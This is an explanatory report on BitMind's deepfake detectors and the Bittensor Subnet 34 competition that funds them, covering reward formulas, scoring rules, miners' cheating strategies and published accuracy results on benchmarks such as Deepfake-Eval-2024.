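# BitMind and deepfake detection on Bittensor

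## What BitMind is and how Bittensor pays for detection

BitMind is a company that makes software to detect AI-generated images, video and audio. It does part of the work in-house and gets the rest from an ongoing competition, in which independent developers submit detectors and earn cryptocurrency based on how well those detectors perform. The competition is Subnet 34 of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in its own tokens for AI work judged useful. BitMind opened the subnet in August 2024 and now bases its production detector, BitMind Forensics (BMF), on winning entries.

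### Deepfakes and the detectors that look for them

"Deepfake" once meant a picture or video in which software had altered someone's face. BitMind uses the word for almost anything a generative model has made or changed, which is roughly what "AI-generated media" means. Its report *Survival of the Fittest Detectors* counts both small edits to a photograph and scenes that never took place as deepfakes.

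A detector is a trained model too. Its developers show it examples they have labelled fake or authentic, and it learns to give the fakes higher scores. It often learns to recognise by-products of how one kind of generator works. For instance, many generators enlarge a small internal picture into the final image, which leaves regular patterns among neighbouring pixels. A detector that relies on those patterns can do very well until someone releases a generator that leaves different ones or a social network blurs them by recompressing the image.

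Measuring a detector takes some care, because the score alone settles nothing: someone has to choose a threshold above which an item counts as fake. Take ten invented images. Four are fakes, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30. Six are authentic, with scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Two thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Fakes flagged | Authentic images flagged | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy |
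|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 75% | 17% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 6 | 50% | 0% | 80% |

Recall is the share of fakes that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of authentic items that it wrongly flags. Accuracy is the share of all ten items that it gets right. The second setting misses twice as many fakes as the first, but accuracy is 80% in both rows, so accuracy alone doesn't show which kinds of errors a detector makes.

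AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of all possible pairs of one fake and one authentic image in which the fake has the higher score. Here that is 21 of 24 pairs, or 0.875. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. However, AUC does not show how a detector behaves at the strict settings that a large platform would need. If ten uploads in 10,000 are fake, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms and at most ten correct ones.

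*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (Miyachi and Uys, 2026) collects evidence that detectors lose accuracy on newer deepfakes. Miyachi and Uys are founders of BitMind, and the argument favors their product, but the studies they cite are by other researchers. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test set of deepfakes that circulated during 2024, leading open-source detectors lost 45–50% of the AUC they had reached on academic tests. A loss that large would lower an AUC of 0.95 to roughly 0.5. No commercial detector in the same test reached 90% accuracy.

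Age explains only part of that fall, because media from social networks has usually been compressed and resized as well. Miyachi and Uys cite another benchmark, Sumsub, in which simple manipulations like these pushed several detectors below chance. Training on newer fakes would not necessarily fix that. They also cite a longitudinal study that gives better evidence of the effect of age. It found that detectors trained on material from before 2023 did measurably worse on fakes from 2024 and 2025.

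BitMind's response is to pay for a steady supply of new detectors and new fakes, and the money comes from Bittensor.

### One payment cycle on Bittensor

Bittensor hosts many competitions, or subnets, each with its own task, scoring rules and owner. Miners do the task, which on Subnet 34 means supplying a detector or, since a redesign in 2025, fakes to test the detectors. Validators test the miners' work under the owner's rules and turn the results into weights, numbers giving the share of the reward each miner should get. A validator typically sends new weights to the blockchain every 100 to 200 blocks, according to Learn Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms*. At 12 seconds per block, that is every 20 to 40 minutes.

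The lists will not agree, and the chain has to make one result out of them. Its formula for this, Yuma Consensus, gives each validator influence in proportion to stake, meaning the tokens that the validator and its backers have committed. The network's documentation, Bittensor's *Emissions*, works through a simplified case with three validators and three miners:

| | Stake | Miner 1 | Miner 2 | Miner 3 |
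|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator A | 40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Validator B | 35 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Validator C | 25 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Consensus weight | | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 26.1% | 41.0% | 32.8% |

For each miner, the chain finds the highest weight supported by validators with about half the stake or more. Validator A gives Miner 1 a weight of 0.60 but holds only 40 of the 100 units of stake. A and B together hold 75, and both give Miner 1 at least 0.20, so 0.20 becomes the consensus. The chain then lowers every higher weight to the consensus, multiplies each resulting weight by its validator's stake and adds up the results. Miner 1 ends with 40 × 0.20 + 35 × 0.20 + 25 × 0.10 = 17.5, out of a total of 67 for all three miners, which is 26.1%. Without the cut, it would have received 33.5%, most of it from Validator A's weight.

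A related calculation determines what validators earn. They earn credit for the miners they back, and more if they recognised a good miner before other validators did. A validator who departs from the consensus earns less.

This prevents validators who hold less than half of a subnet's stake from lifting a miner above the level that the rest accept, but validators who hold more than half can still do so. Validators can also agree on inaccurate results, since they will agree perfectly if they all run the same poor test. Learn Bittensor's *Incentive Mechanism* warns that miners will exploit any shortcut that fools validators, and it leaves the subnet's owner to design a test without one. The quality of Subnet 34's detectors therefore depends far more on BitMind's scoring rules than on the blockchain.

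Payment normally follows every 360 blocks, about 72 minutes, in the subnet's own token, called alpha. Holders can exchange alpha for TAO, the network's main token. By default, the subnet's owner gets 18%, miners get 41%, and validators and the people who stake with them get 41%. Part of the validators' portion goes to holders of TAO staked on the network as a whole. The split was fixed for most of Subnet 34's life, but an upgrade in October 2026, listed in Bittensor's *Releases*, lets owners change it once a week. An owner may now take between 0% and 33%, as long as miners get at least 33% and validators no more than 50%. The upgrade did not itself change any subnet's split, so BitMind still receives 18% unless it has since changed its share.

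A subnet in its first years pays out up to one alpha token per block, or 7,200 a day, and the rate first halves at 10.5 million tokens. Subnet 34 had about 5.7 million in circulation when CoinGecko's *BitMind* listed the token in 2026, at a price near $2.70. By a rough calculation using the default split, miners would share about 2,950 tokens a day, worth about $8,000 at that price, and BitMind would receive about 1,300, worth about $3,500. Participants who all sold at once would drive the price down, because the whole daily payout was worth nearly half of the roughly $40,000 of the token traded in a day.

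The price of alpha depends partly on a second stream of emissions. The chain creates 0.5 TAO per block, half the rate before December 2025, and uses it to support the markets in which the subnets' tokens trade. Subnets with higher token prices get more. Since July 2026, an "emission gate" has also reduced the share that goes to subnets with weak demand. By default, a subnet ranked 32nd keeps half of its weight, and one ranked far lower keeps very little. Bittensor's *The V440 Upgrade* (2026) calculated that the share of new TAO going to the 94 subnets below the threshold would fall from 38.4% to 12.5%.

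Subnet 34's "share of emissions" is its share of this TAO. The newsletter writer onchainlu put it at 1.6% in late 2024 in *Deep-Dive into BitMind*. Learn Bittensor's undated page *BitMind* gives 2.15%, or about 0.0215 TAO per block, which fits the rate of one TAO per block that ended in December 2025. Neither figure is reliable for late 2026, because Bittensor changed the formula three times between November 2025 and July 2026. According to Learn Bittensor's *Emission*, the formula switched from token prices to net flows of staked TAO in November 2025 and returned to prices in June 2026. The third change was the gate.

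### BitMind's history and products

Ken Jon Miyachi, the chief executive, and Dylan Uys, the chief technology officer, founded BitMind in 2024. According to Onchainlu, Karia Samaroo is a third co-founder and the chief operating officer. Miyachi had worked at Amazon and as a blockchain researcher at NEAR, and Uys had worked in computer vision. By late 2024 the company had ten full-time staff and had raised $750,000 in a funding round that Canonical led and the NEAR Foundation joined.

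Emissions were already a substantial second source of income. Onchainlu estimated that BitMind's 18% share had brought in about 376 TAO in the first months, then worth around $226,000. BitMind also ran miners on Subnet 34, so it competed for rewards under scoring rules it had written, which was awkward even if nobody abused the arrangement.

The subnet handled only still images when it launched on 5 August 2024. BitMind (2024) supplied a baseline detector, which used the neighbouring-pixel method, for miners to improve on. Validators sent miners a mix of real and synthetic images, each randomly altered beforehand. At launch, users could upload a picture to a web page or install Agent Smith, a browser extension that marks suspect images on the page being viewed. Other developers could send requests to the subnet from their own programs through an API. Bots for X, Discord and Telegram followed.

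These applications used the miners directly. *Survival of the Fittest Detectors* explains that miners earned nothing for answering users' requests, because nobody knew the right answers and so nobody could score the replies. To get miners to answer anyway, BitMind made the requests look exactly like scored tests, so a miner who ignored a request risked ignoring a test.

BitMind added proper video detection in late 2024, with version 2 of the subnet. Until then, the system had handled a video by sending miners its thumbnail, which doesn't show movement. For version 2, BitMind added three text-to-video generators and two collections with more than a million real videos between them, and let miners submit models that compare frames over time. At first, video counted for only 10% of the reward weight and images for 90%. In August 2025 BitMind announced the redesign of the competition and, five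 days later, a mobile app.

By 2026 the company's API offered separate models for images, video and audio. Miyachi and Uys describe the image and video models as ones BitMind built itself from what the competition had produced, so a customer's request no longer has to be sent to many miners. In July 2026 they described Subnet 34 as an ongoing competition, and CoinGecko listed the subnet under BitMind's name that year.

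### Related projects on Bittensor

Apex, which is Subnet 1, resembles Subnet 34 in form, but its useful product is the generator rather than the detector. The company Macrocosmos operates it. *Generative Adversarial Mining on Decentralized Networks*, by Macrocosmos researchers Quinque, Brady and Cruz (2026), describes a guessing game over text. Either a miner or a validator answers a question, with equal probability, and a group of other miners guesses which of the two it was. Each correct guesser receives an equal fraction of a point, and the generator gets whatever the wrong guessers failed to earn. Validators may use more time and computing power, so miners have to match their answers with fewer resources. Because AI produces both the miners' and the validators' answers, Apex does not distinguish human writing from machine writing. It also does not detect AI-generated images or video.

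Yanez, which runs Subnet 54, is closer to BitMind's business. It makes synthetic faces that identity-checking companies use to test their systems. In 2026 the two agreed to build a detector of faked face images for the checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges run on new customers. BitMind contributes its detection model and infrastructure, while Yanez contributes experience in biometrics and the face data that the partners use to fine-tune the model. The fullest account is *Two Subnets, One Model* by macrozack, a newsletter editor who has worked with both founders and writes as an enthusiast. When it appeared, the model was still in development and the partners had not yet released the benchmark results they had promised.

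## How Subnet 34 scores and rewards detectors

BitMind has paid for detectors under two different designs. At first, miners ran detectors on their own servers and answered validators' tests around the clock. Under the Generative Adversarial Subnet (GAS), which BitMind introduced in August 2025, miners upload their detectors and BitMind's pipeline tests them. Other miners make fakes for those tests.

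### Live detectors and one-minute tests

In the first design, each validator kept a store of real and synthetic media. The real items came from public collections such as Open Images and MS-COCO. To make a fake, the validator's software captioned a real picture, expanded the caption with a language model and passed the text to one of fifteen generators. Real and fake items showed similar subjects, so a detector could not do well just by learning what people like to generate. Three of the generators repainted only part of the original picture, producing a "semi-synthetic" image.

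According to *Survival of the Fittest Detectors*, validators sent a test to fifty randomly chosen miners every minute. The random alterations had four levels of strength. The mildest only cropped and resized the item. Stronger levels rotated it by up to 20 degrees, flipped it, changed its colours or compressed it, and the strongest added noise and blur.

Validators scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines all four possible outcomes in one number:

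MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of fakes the detector flags, and FN is the number it misses. TN is the number of authentic items it passes, and FP is the number it wrongly flags. A perfect detector scores 1, one that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1.

For the ten invented images used earlier to explain recall, the MCC at a threshold of 0.50 is (3 × 5 − 1 × 1) / √(4 × 4 × 6 × 6), or about 0.58. At 0.75 it is about 0.61. A detector that called every image authentic would classify 60% of them correctly, but its MCC would be 0 by convention.

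Each validator calculated one MCC for telling authentic from synthetic media and another for sorting media into authentic, semi-synthetic and wholly synthetic. It combined the two into a score, x, and set the reward at 1/(p − x), where p is a constant larger than any score a miner can reach. This formula heavily favours the top scorers. If p were 1.1, a miner with a score of 0.8 would get 3.3 and one with 0.9 would get 5, which is 50% more for a score one-eighth higher.

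The validator then updated each miner's moving average to 0.05 × the new reward + 0.95 × the old average. One lucky answer changed the average very little, but after 14 updates about half of it came from new results. A validator that tested fifty of about 240 miners every minute would update each miner 14 times in a little over an hour, so the average smoothed out only brief fluctuations. Every 72 minutes, validators turned their averages into weights, which Yuma Consensus combined.

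### Looking images up instead of detecting them

Because the real images came from public collections, a miner could store those collections and check whether an incoming picture was in them. The miner could then label any match as real without running a detector.

BitMind tested whether its random alterations prevented this. It used a model to turn 100,000 unaltered images into embeddings, lists of 768 numbers that are similar for similar pictures. It put the embeddings in a searchable database, altered every image once and looked up the altered copies. When BitMind had only rotated, cropped or flipped the images, the top result was the right original about 42% of the time. When it also added mild distortions such as colour changes, compression, blur or noise, this fell to 17.55%.

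In a second experiment, BitMind simulated a miner that accepted the closest match only if it was closer than the second closest by a large enough margin. The extra distortions reduced the miner's accuracy in recovering originals only from 36.75% to 34.15%. The simulated miner stored only the originals, so BitMind's argument that storing every possible altered version of every image would cost too much does not apply to it. Lookup also did not have to work every time, because a miner could run an ordinary detector on any images that lookup missed.

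### Why BitMind gave up live detectors

BitMind's *GAS* (dated 2024, though it describes the 2025 redesign) lists several other problems. Miners had to keep expensive graphics processors running all day and handle bursts of more than 1,000 requests a second. Rewards therefore depended on uptime and speed as well as accuracy, and a good detector on a weak server could lose to a worse one.

Some miners coordinated denial-of-service attacks on rivals, flooding their servers with traffic so that they could not answer and therefore could not score. Others tried to occupy as many of the subnet's 256 places as possible. A Learn Bittensor snapshot from before the redesign shows 240 miners and 15 validators in those places, and a registration cost of about 0.97 TAO.

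According to BitMind's *Platform Documentation*, an image that a customer sent to the API went to a validator, which returned predictions from up to 50 miners. Business customers could not send sensitive material this way because the miners were strangers running their own machines. Routing images through a validator and miners also made every answer slower.

BitMind dealt with most of these problems by asking miners for their models rather than the models' answers. It could then test every detector on similar hardware and serve customers from its own infrastructure.

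### How a fake gets into the tests

GAS started with only detectors. When BitMind (2025) announced the design on 15 August, it listed generative miners as "coming soon". These miners widened the range of fakes because they can use any open model or outside service. Validators had previously been limited to generators they could run themselves, which excluded closed systems such as Midjourney and Sora.

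A validator first sends the miner a prompt. *How BitMind's Self-Evolving Detection System Works* (Miyachi, 2026) gives the example of a realistic video of a person speaking in a Mario Kart T-shirt. The miner generates the video and returns it. The validator then checks that the video matches the prompt and looks for C2PA metadata, a cryptographically signed record of where a file came from and how it was made. Without a check on origin, a miner could submit a genuine video and get credit for fooling detectors that correctly called it authentic.

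BitMind's post on GAS described the C2PA check as a plan, but in July 2026 Miyachi and Uys described it as strict and already in use. Its coverage is less clear, because the images they released with their paper carry C2PA data only "where available", and some come from miners who did not disclose how they made them. A real photograph can also match a prompt, so a match does not prove that such an image is synthetic.

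Media that pass the checks go into GAS-Station, a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. In January 2026 Miyachi said it held more than 600,000 images and 200,000 videos. The image set that Miyachi and Uys released in July is smaller and more recent. It contains 50,399 images, sorted by week, that 78 generative miners made over ten weeks from May to July. Anyone can download the data, including miners who want to train a better detector.

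Validators refresh their set of test media about every four hours, according to Miyachi and Uys, but in March 2026 the front page of BitMind's code repository listed a weekly refresh for the benchmark datasets. A new kind of fake could therefore enter the test set within hours but not affect detectors' scores for several days.

Generative miners earn a base reward for valid media, multiplied by a factor that rises with the share of their fakes that fool the detectors. The bonus from this factor comes late because the detectors have to be run on the media first. As detectors improve, generative miners have to make harder fakes to keep earning the bonus, so BitMind does not have to pick every new test by hand. However, the bonus rewards fakes that fool the current detectors, and these may differ from the fakes in circulation.

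### How a detector gets tested

A discriminative miner packages a trained model and uploads it. Each miner registration can have one model for images, one for video and one for audio, and BitMind scores the three separately. Miners still need computing power for training, but they no longer need to keep a server online. BitMind can inspect the uploaded weights, so it can look for copies of other miners' models.

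The model first takes an entrance exam on a small part of the benchmark. If it scores below a set threshold, it does not advance to the full test. The exam also records how much memory the model needs and how fast it runs, which BitMind uses to assign a suitable machine for the full test.

That test, gasbench, mixes public datasets, new GAS-Station media and a private holdout that miners cannot see. Miyachi roughly estimates that the collections behind it contain 15 to 25 million images. They include well-known sets of real faces, such as CelebA-HQ and LFW, which miners can download and train on, so the holdout is the better check on whether a detector generalizes. Part of the holdout comes from suspicious media that users upload to BitMind's applications, labeled by the community or by experts. Those labels may be wrong, because even an expert may not be able to tell whether a convincing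 picture is fake.

Uploading the model also blocks a simple form of collusion. If detectors ran live on miners' own servers, someone running both a generative miner and a detector could record every fake the generator made and have the detector's server check incoming items against that list. The detector would seem highly accurate, and the same fakes would earn a bonus for fooling other miners' detectors. BitMind instead runs the uploaded model in an isolated container, where it cannot access a list on the miner's server.

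A generative miner could still, in principle, hide a faint pattern in its fakes and train its own detector to recognise it. Publishing the fakes gives rivals a chance to learn the pattern too, but only after some delay. Testing on media from many other sources limits what such a detector could gain.

### The 2026 score

The first design mainly rewarded correct decisions. The score in use by March 2026 also rewards calibration, which is how well a detector's stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a well-calibrated detector gives each of a hundred items a 90% chance of being fake, about ninety of them are fake.

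To measure this, BitMind uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the detector's stated probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 for a fake and 0 for an authentic item. A fake that receives 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 before averaging, while one that receives 0.30 adds 0.49. The ten images in the earlier example give a Brier score of about 0.14. A detector that answered 0.5 every time would get 0.25, and a perfect one would get 0. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well the detector separates fakes from authentic items.

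BitMind puts both measures on a common scale and inverts the Brier score so that higher is better. Miyachi and Uys give this formula for the result:

Score = (MCC^1.2 × Brier^1.8)^(1/3)

This is a weighted geometric mean, with 40% of the weight on MCC and 60% on the Brier term. A detector with normalised values of 0.9 for MCC and 0.6 for Brier scores about 0.71, while one with 0.8 for both scores 0.8. Swapping the first detector's values would raise its score to about 0.77, because the Brier term has more weight.

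Multiplying the terms penalizes a serious weakness more than an ordinary weighted average would. For example, values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.24 instead of 0.42. A miner therefore has good reason to avoid a detector that is usually right but wildly overconfident when it is wrong. Miyachi also lists speed among the things BitMind scores, but this formula has no term for it.

### Winner-take-all and the falling threshold

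Under the first design, a miner slightly behind the leader still earned something. Miyachi and Uys write that under GAS, the best detector in each modality takes that round's whole reward. But Miyachi wrote in January 2026 that the top miners receive "the majority" of rewards, and the repository's front page refers to rewards in proportion to accuracy.

Winner-take-all payment invites small, cheap improvements. A miner could train a near-copy of the leading detector, gain a fraction of a point and take all the money. BitMind's post on GAS describes a rule against this, which sets a higher bar for challengers after each change of leader:

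T(x) = max(S + ε, (S + boost) × e^(−kx))

T is the score that a challenger has to beat, S is the new leader's score, and x is the time since the new leader took the lead. The boost is 2.5 times the new leader's improvement, up to 0.05. The floor, S + ε, keeps T at least 0.01 above S. The post gives these numbers as examples, so the live settings may have been different.

Suppose a new detector raises the best score from 0.85 to 0.87. The bar then jumps to 0.92, which is the new score plus 2.5 times the 0.02 improvement. The constant k is set so that the bar falls to the floor of 0.88 over 140 payment cycles of 72 minutes, or exactly a week. Halfway through, the bar is about 0.90.

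The delay gives a miner who makes a real advance some time to earn from it, but it can also hold back a better detector. In this example, a rival that scored 0.89 on the first day would beat the leader by 0.02, but the bar would not fall to 0.89 for about five days.

It is unclear whether BitMind still uses the rule. The repository's front page in March 2026 gives the new score without mentioning a threshold, and Miyachi and Uys describe the live competition only as winner-take-all in each round. If each round starts afresh, a recent leader is no longer protected.

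### From a winning entry to BMF

BitMind's post on GAS promised business customers the same models that had topped the leaderboard. By 2026, BitMind was modifying the winning models before they reached customers. Miyachi and Uys explain that it makes BMF by taking the design of winning entries from successive rounds, training it further and adding parts of its own.

The image detector is an ensemble, a set of models whose outputs BitMind combines. Three of its four branches come from winning entries and use the vision models ConvNeXt, EVA and CLIP. BitMind trained the final layers of these three further and added a fourth branch that uses DINOv3. ConvNeXt and EVA each have one-sixth of the weight, while CLIP and DINOv3 each have one-third. BitMind aims to combine models that learned in different ways, so that they are less likely to make the same mistake.

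All four branches start from vision models that other researchers had trained on large collections of images. The miners found a combination that worked well for detection and trained it for that task, which is useful but a much smaller contribution than inventing a detector from scratch.

BitMind built the two video detectors by extending this image ensemble. The general one examines eight frames at a time and adds layers that compare them. The other, for videos of people, crops each frame around the face and adds one branch for motion and another for patterns in the image's frequencies. Miyachi and Uys say BitMind trained both on data from the competition, but do not identify a winning video entry as the starting point for either. The subnet's effect on the product is therefore easier to trace for images than for video.

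Updates also seem to be less regular than BitMind once suggested. In January 2026, Miyachi wrote that the best models went into the production system every week. But when Miyachi and Uys published their evaluation in July, the API was running a version from 15 April, which they say lets outsiders check the exact model they tested. They argue that each version's training data is only days behind the newest generators, but that gap is measured on the day BitMind exports the version, and by July customers were using one that was about three months old.

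## BitMind's own accuracy tests

BitMind has published accuracy figures for two products. The older figures are for the live miners whose answers it combined under the first design, and the newer ones are for BMF, the detector it now builds itself.

### Early tests of the live miners

In an undated early benchmark, BitMind sent 11,000 images through the subnet's API and classified 88% of them correctly. Other ways of combining the miners' answers raised accuracy to 91%. The 5,000 real images came from Google Images, filtered to 2017 or earlier, before AI image generators were common. Of the 6,000 fakes, 2,000 came from a Reddit forum for AI art and from Flickr pictures tagged as artificial intelligence. The other 4,000 were "mirrors", AI-generated images of the same subjects as the real pictures.

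The subnet caught about 83% of the Reddit and Flickr fakes and between 87% and 97% of the mirrors, depending on the generator. It also wrongly flagged 14% of the real images. All four generators that made the mirrors are on BitMind's list of models that validators used to test miners, so two-thirds of the fakes came from generators that the subnet paid miners to detect, which raised the average.

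*Survival of the Fittest Detectors* covers a larger test, with 46,000 real images and more than 125,000 synthetic ones. BitMind combined the miners' scores in three ways. These are the results for the one that did best on most of the fakes, an average that limits how many identical scores can count:

| Source | Type | Generator in validators' tests? | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Real | – | 91.95% |
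| Google Images | Real | – | 90.17% |
| SDXL mirrors | Fake | Yes | 98.53% |
| RealVis mirrors | Fake | Yes | 95.81% |
| Flux mirrors | Fake | Yes | 88.16% |
| Flickr | Fake | Unknown mix | 82.06% |
| Reddit | Fake | Unknown mix | 77.91% |
| DiffusionDB | Fake | No | 50.61% |
| Midjourney | Fake | No | 42.62% |

BitMind excluded images from the live competition from this test, so the pictures were new to the miners. The miners were already familiar with the SDXL generator and caught nearly all of its images, but they passed more than half of Midjourney's as real. BitMind described the DiffusionDB result as near chance, which slightly understates it. The miners flagged only 8–10% of real images, and flagging pictures at random at that rate would have caught only 8–10% of the fakes.

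The gap suggests that miners trained for the generators that earned them money. Learning to detect Midjourney images took time and computing power but earned nothing, because validators never tested for it. Pay may not explain the whole gap, since BitMind says the Midjourney and DiffusionDB images were generally of lower quality than those in its tests. But the result closely fits the incentive, so the list of generators in the tests largely determined which ones the product could detect well.

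Combining scores from many miners did little to improve accuracy because nearly all of them made the same mistakes. They agreed with one another at least 96% of the time on every source, including Midjourney, where they were mostly wrong.

BitMind's web page for *Survival of the Fittest Detectors* leaves out the weak results. It gives the 98.53% figure and "real-world detection capabilities up to 91.95%". The second number is the accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of authentic photographs, so it measures how often the miners correctly identified real photographs as real, not how many real-world deepfakes they caught.

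### BMF on deepfakes that circulated in 2024

In July 2026, Miyachi and Uys published a much broader evaluation. They tested the 15 April 2026 version of BMF on nineteen public datasets, with the threshold fixed at 0.5 and no adjustments for individual datasets. They did not run competing detectors, so all their comparisons are with results published by others.

The most informative of these datasets is *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), because its fakes had already circulated among the public. It contains media that people had flagged as suspicious on social networks or submitted to TrueMedia.org, a free detection service first used by journalists and fact-checkers. A team of seven labelled each item by tracing its source and looking for signs of manipulation, and dropped the items they could not classify. When the team's leader rechecked a sample, one label was real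 and the other fake for 2.1% of videos and no images. Chandra and colleagues concluded that a good detector should be able to reach at least 90% accuracy.

BMF did not reach that level on either images or videos:

| | BMF, April 2026 | Commercial detector with the best AUC, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Images, AUC | 0.915 | 0.90 |
| Images, accuracy | 85.8% | 82% |
| Videos, AUC | 0.822 | 0.79 |
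| Videos, accuracy | 73.0% | 78% |

On images, Miyachi and Uys call the result a tie, because the 95% confidence interval for BMF's AUC runs from 0.893 to 0.932 and includes 0.90. On video, they claim at most a marginal improvement. The accuracy figures are less favourable to BMF than the AUCs. Its video detector was less accurate than the commercial one. On images, another commercial detector in the benchmark had a lower AUC of 0.88 but reached 86% accuracy, about the same as BMF.

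BMF's results also came sixteen months after those of the commercial detectors, whose makers may have improved them since. Chandra and colleagues ran the best commercial detectors on all 2,036 videos, while BMF was tested on 814, the same number they had set aside for testing retrained models. GenConViT, an open-source model they retrained on the other 60% of the benchmark, is a closer comparison. It reached an AUC of 0.82 and an accuracy of 75%. According to Miyachi and Uys, BMF matched it without that training.

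At least one published AUC for the images is higher than 0.90. *Compass Vision Achieves Best Performance*, a post on the site of the detection company Blackbird.AI, reports 0.93 for a November 2024 version of the company's detector. This is also a vendor's test of its own product, and its figure is just inside BMF's confidence interval.

### Catching fakes without flooding moderators

Miyachi and Uys tested BMF on Deepfake-Eval-2024 with a threshold strict enough that it wrongly flagged only 1% of authentic items. At that threshold, it caught 58% of the fake images but only 24% of the fake videos. They published these figures partly because a University College Dublin test had found that BitMind's detector caught few fakes in practice.

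Suppose a platform receives 10,000 videos, of which 100 are fake. At the strict setting, BMF would catch 24 fakes and miss 76. It would also flag 1% of the 9,900 authentic videos, which is 99 false alarms. The same calculation for other settings gives:

| Detector and setting | Fakes caught | Fakes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video, 1% false positives | 24 | 76 | 99 |
| Video, threshold of 0.5 | 58 | 42 | about 1,360 |
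| Images, 1% false positives | 58 | 42 | 99 |

About one flagged video in five would be fake at the strict setting, but only about one in 25 at the normal threshold, because BMF wrongly flagged 59 of the 429 authentic videos in the test. Ordinary uploads may be easier to classify than the test videos, since people often sent TrueMedia.org items they could not judge themselves. But the platform would also have to find the right threshold, which takes a good supply of media of known origin.

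On images, the older commercial detector with an AUC of 0.90 seems to have done better than BMF at the strict setting a moderator would choose, even though its AUC was slightly lower. It caught 71% of the fakes with a precision of 99%, meaning that 99% of the images it flagged were fake. Given the number of real and fake images in the set, its false-positive rate was roughly 1%. At about the same rate, BMF caught 58% of the fakes.

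In July 2026 BitMind advertised "95% accuracy on real-world deepfakes" on its home page without naming the test. This figure is well above the 85.8% and 73.0% on Deepfake-Eval-2024. It is closer to BMF's results on WildRF, a set of images from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, where its accuracies on fakes and on authentic images averaged between 91% and 95%.

### Easier datasets and outright failures

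BMF does far better on most collections of AI-generated images than on Deepfake-Eval-2024. The gap is wider for recall at a 1% false-positive rate than for AUC:

| Dataset | Contents | AUC | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenImage | Images from older generators | 0.9999 | 99.9% |
| WildRF, Twitter | Images from social media | 0.998 | 95.7% |
| Community Forensics | Images from 21 generators | 0.991 | 95.8% |
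| RAID, unaltered | AI-generated images | 0.969 | 71.0% |
| Sumsub, all versions | Face swaps, some altered | 0.872 | 53.2% |

The detector for videos of people also did well on older face-swap collections. Its AUC on DFDC was 0.947, compared with a published 0.843 for Effort, a specialist face-swap detector. BMF's score comes from a subset of about 1,000 videos. The comparison reflects training data as well as design, because Effort trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 dataset, while BMF trained on a much larger collection that BitMind keeps adding to.

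BMF's clearest failure was on Hourglass, one of the 21 generators in the Community Forensics test. Its AUC there was 0.856, whereas it separated real from fake almost perfectly for 18 of the generators. Hourglass works on the pixels directly instead of enlarging a small internal picture, and Miyachi and Uys suspect that BMF partly relies on traces of the enlargement. They add that this cannot be the full explanation, because BMF detects Imagen 3 well, and Imagen 3 comes from a family that also works on pixels.

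BMF often misses inpainted pictures, in which a generator has repainted part of a real image. On AI-GenBench, a set with 36 generators, it caught 86.3% of all fakes at the normal threshold of 0.5, but only 41–53% of those from four inpainting models. The AUC for each of these models was still at least 0.98, which means BMF usually scored the repainted pictures higher than authentic ones. Many still scored below 0.5, probably because most of each picture was real. A lower threshold would catch more of them but would also flag more authentic images.

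Simple changes to a file can also hide a face swap. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) describes the Sumsub test, named after the identity-checking company where Pirogov and Artemev work. They built it from more than 500,000 face swaps. They shrank the fakes to at most 128 pixels, compressed them as JPEGs or sharpened the faces with the tool GPEN. BMF's AUC fell from 0.936 on the original images to 0.799 on the shrunken ones and 0.855 on the JPEGs. On one group of shrunken face swaps, it performed close to chance.

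MAT, a detector from 2021, scored higher than BMF on both kinds of degraded image, at 0.828 and 0.892. But that lead may not mean much, because Pirogov and Artemev altered only the fakes. They found that compression itself helped MAT identify the fakes, so its score rose when the images got worse. The same flaw could help explain BMF's unusually high AUC of 0.996 on the sharpened fakes.

BMF was also poorly calibrated on the Sumsub images. Across all versions of the images, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was about 48 percentage points, compared with 3 to 9 points on most other datasets. The competition rewards miners for calibration, but BMF's probabilities were still unreliable on altered images.

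RAID contains images with small changes designed to fool seven detectors other than BMF. BMF's AUC still fell from 0.969 to 0.821 at a medium strength and 0.695 at the highest. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 71% to 26% and 11% at those strengths. Someone who could test images against BMF's own API might reduce its accuracy further with smaller changes.

### Does the competition keep BMF current?

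To test this, Miyachi and Uys ran three successive versions on the same media from recent generators and matching authentic items. The video set included fakes from Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

| Version | AUC on images | AUC on videos |
|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | 0.842 | 0.864 |
| January 2026 | 0.891 | 0.904 |
| 15 April 2026 | 0.902 | 0.936 |

The improvement is real, but the later versions had trained on other media from the same generator families as the test items, though not on the items themselves. Miyachi and Uys had picked generators that were missing from the November version's training data. The November scores therefore measure how well BMF handles unfamiliar generators, while the later scores measure how much it improves once BitMind adds those generators to the training data. Neither of the later scores measures how well the April version would handle a generator released in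 May.

A second test comes closer to that. Miyachi and Uys ran the April version on images and videos that generative miners had added to GAS-Station between late June and 8 July, more than two months after BitMind froze that version. It detected 92.3% of 16,068 fake images and 80.0% of 17,039 fake videos. None of these items existed when BMF was trained, but many could have come from generators represented in its training data.

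This test had no authentic items, so it could not measure a false-positive rate. A detector that called everything fake would have scored 100%. Recall changed little from week to week, falling from 92.9% to 91.7% on images and rising from 78.9% to 81.4% on videos. That is encouraging for customers using a version a few months old, but three weeks is a short time, and there is no matching figure from April to show whether performance had already dropped.

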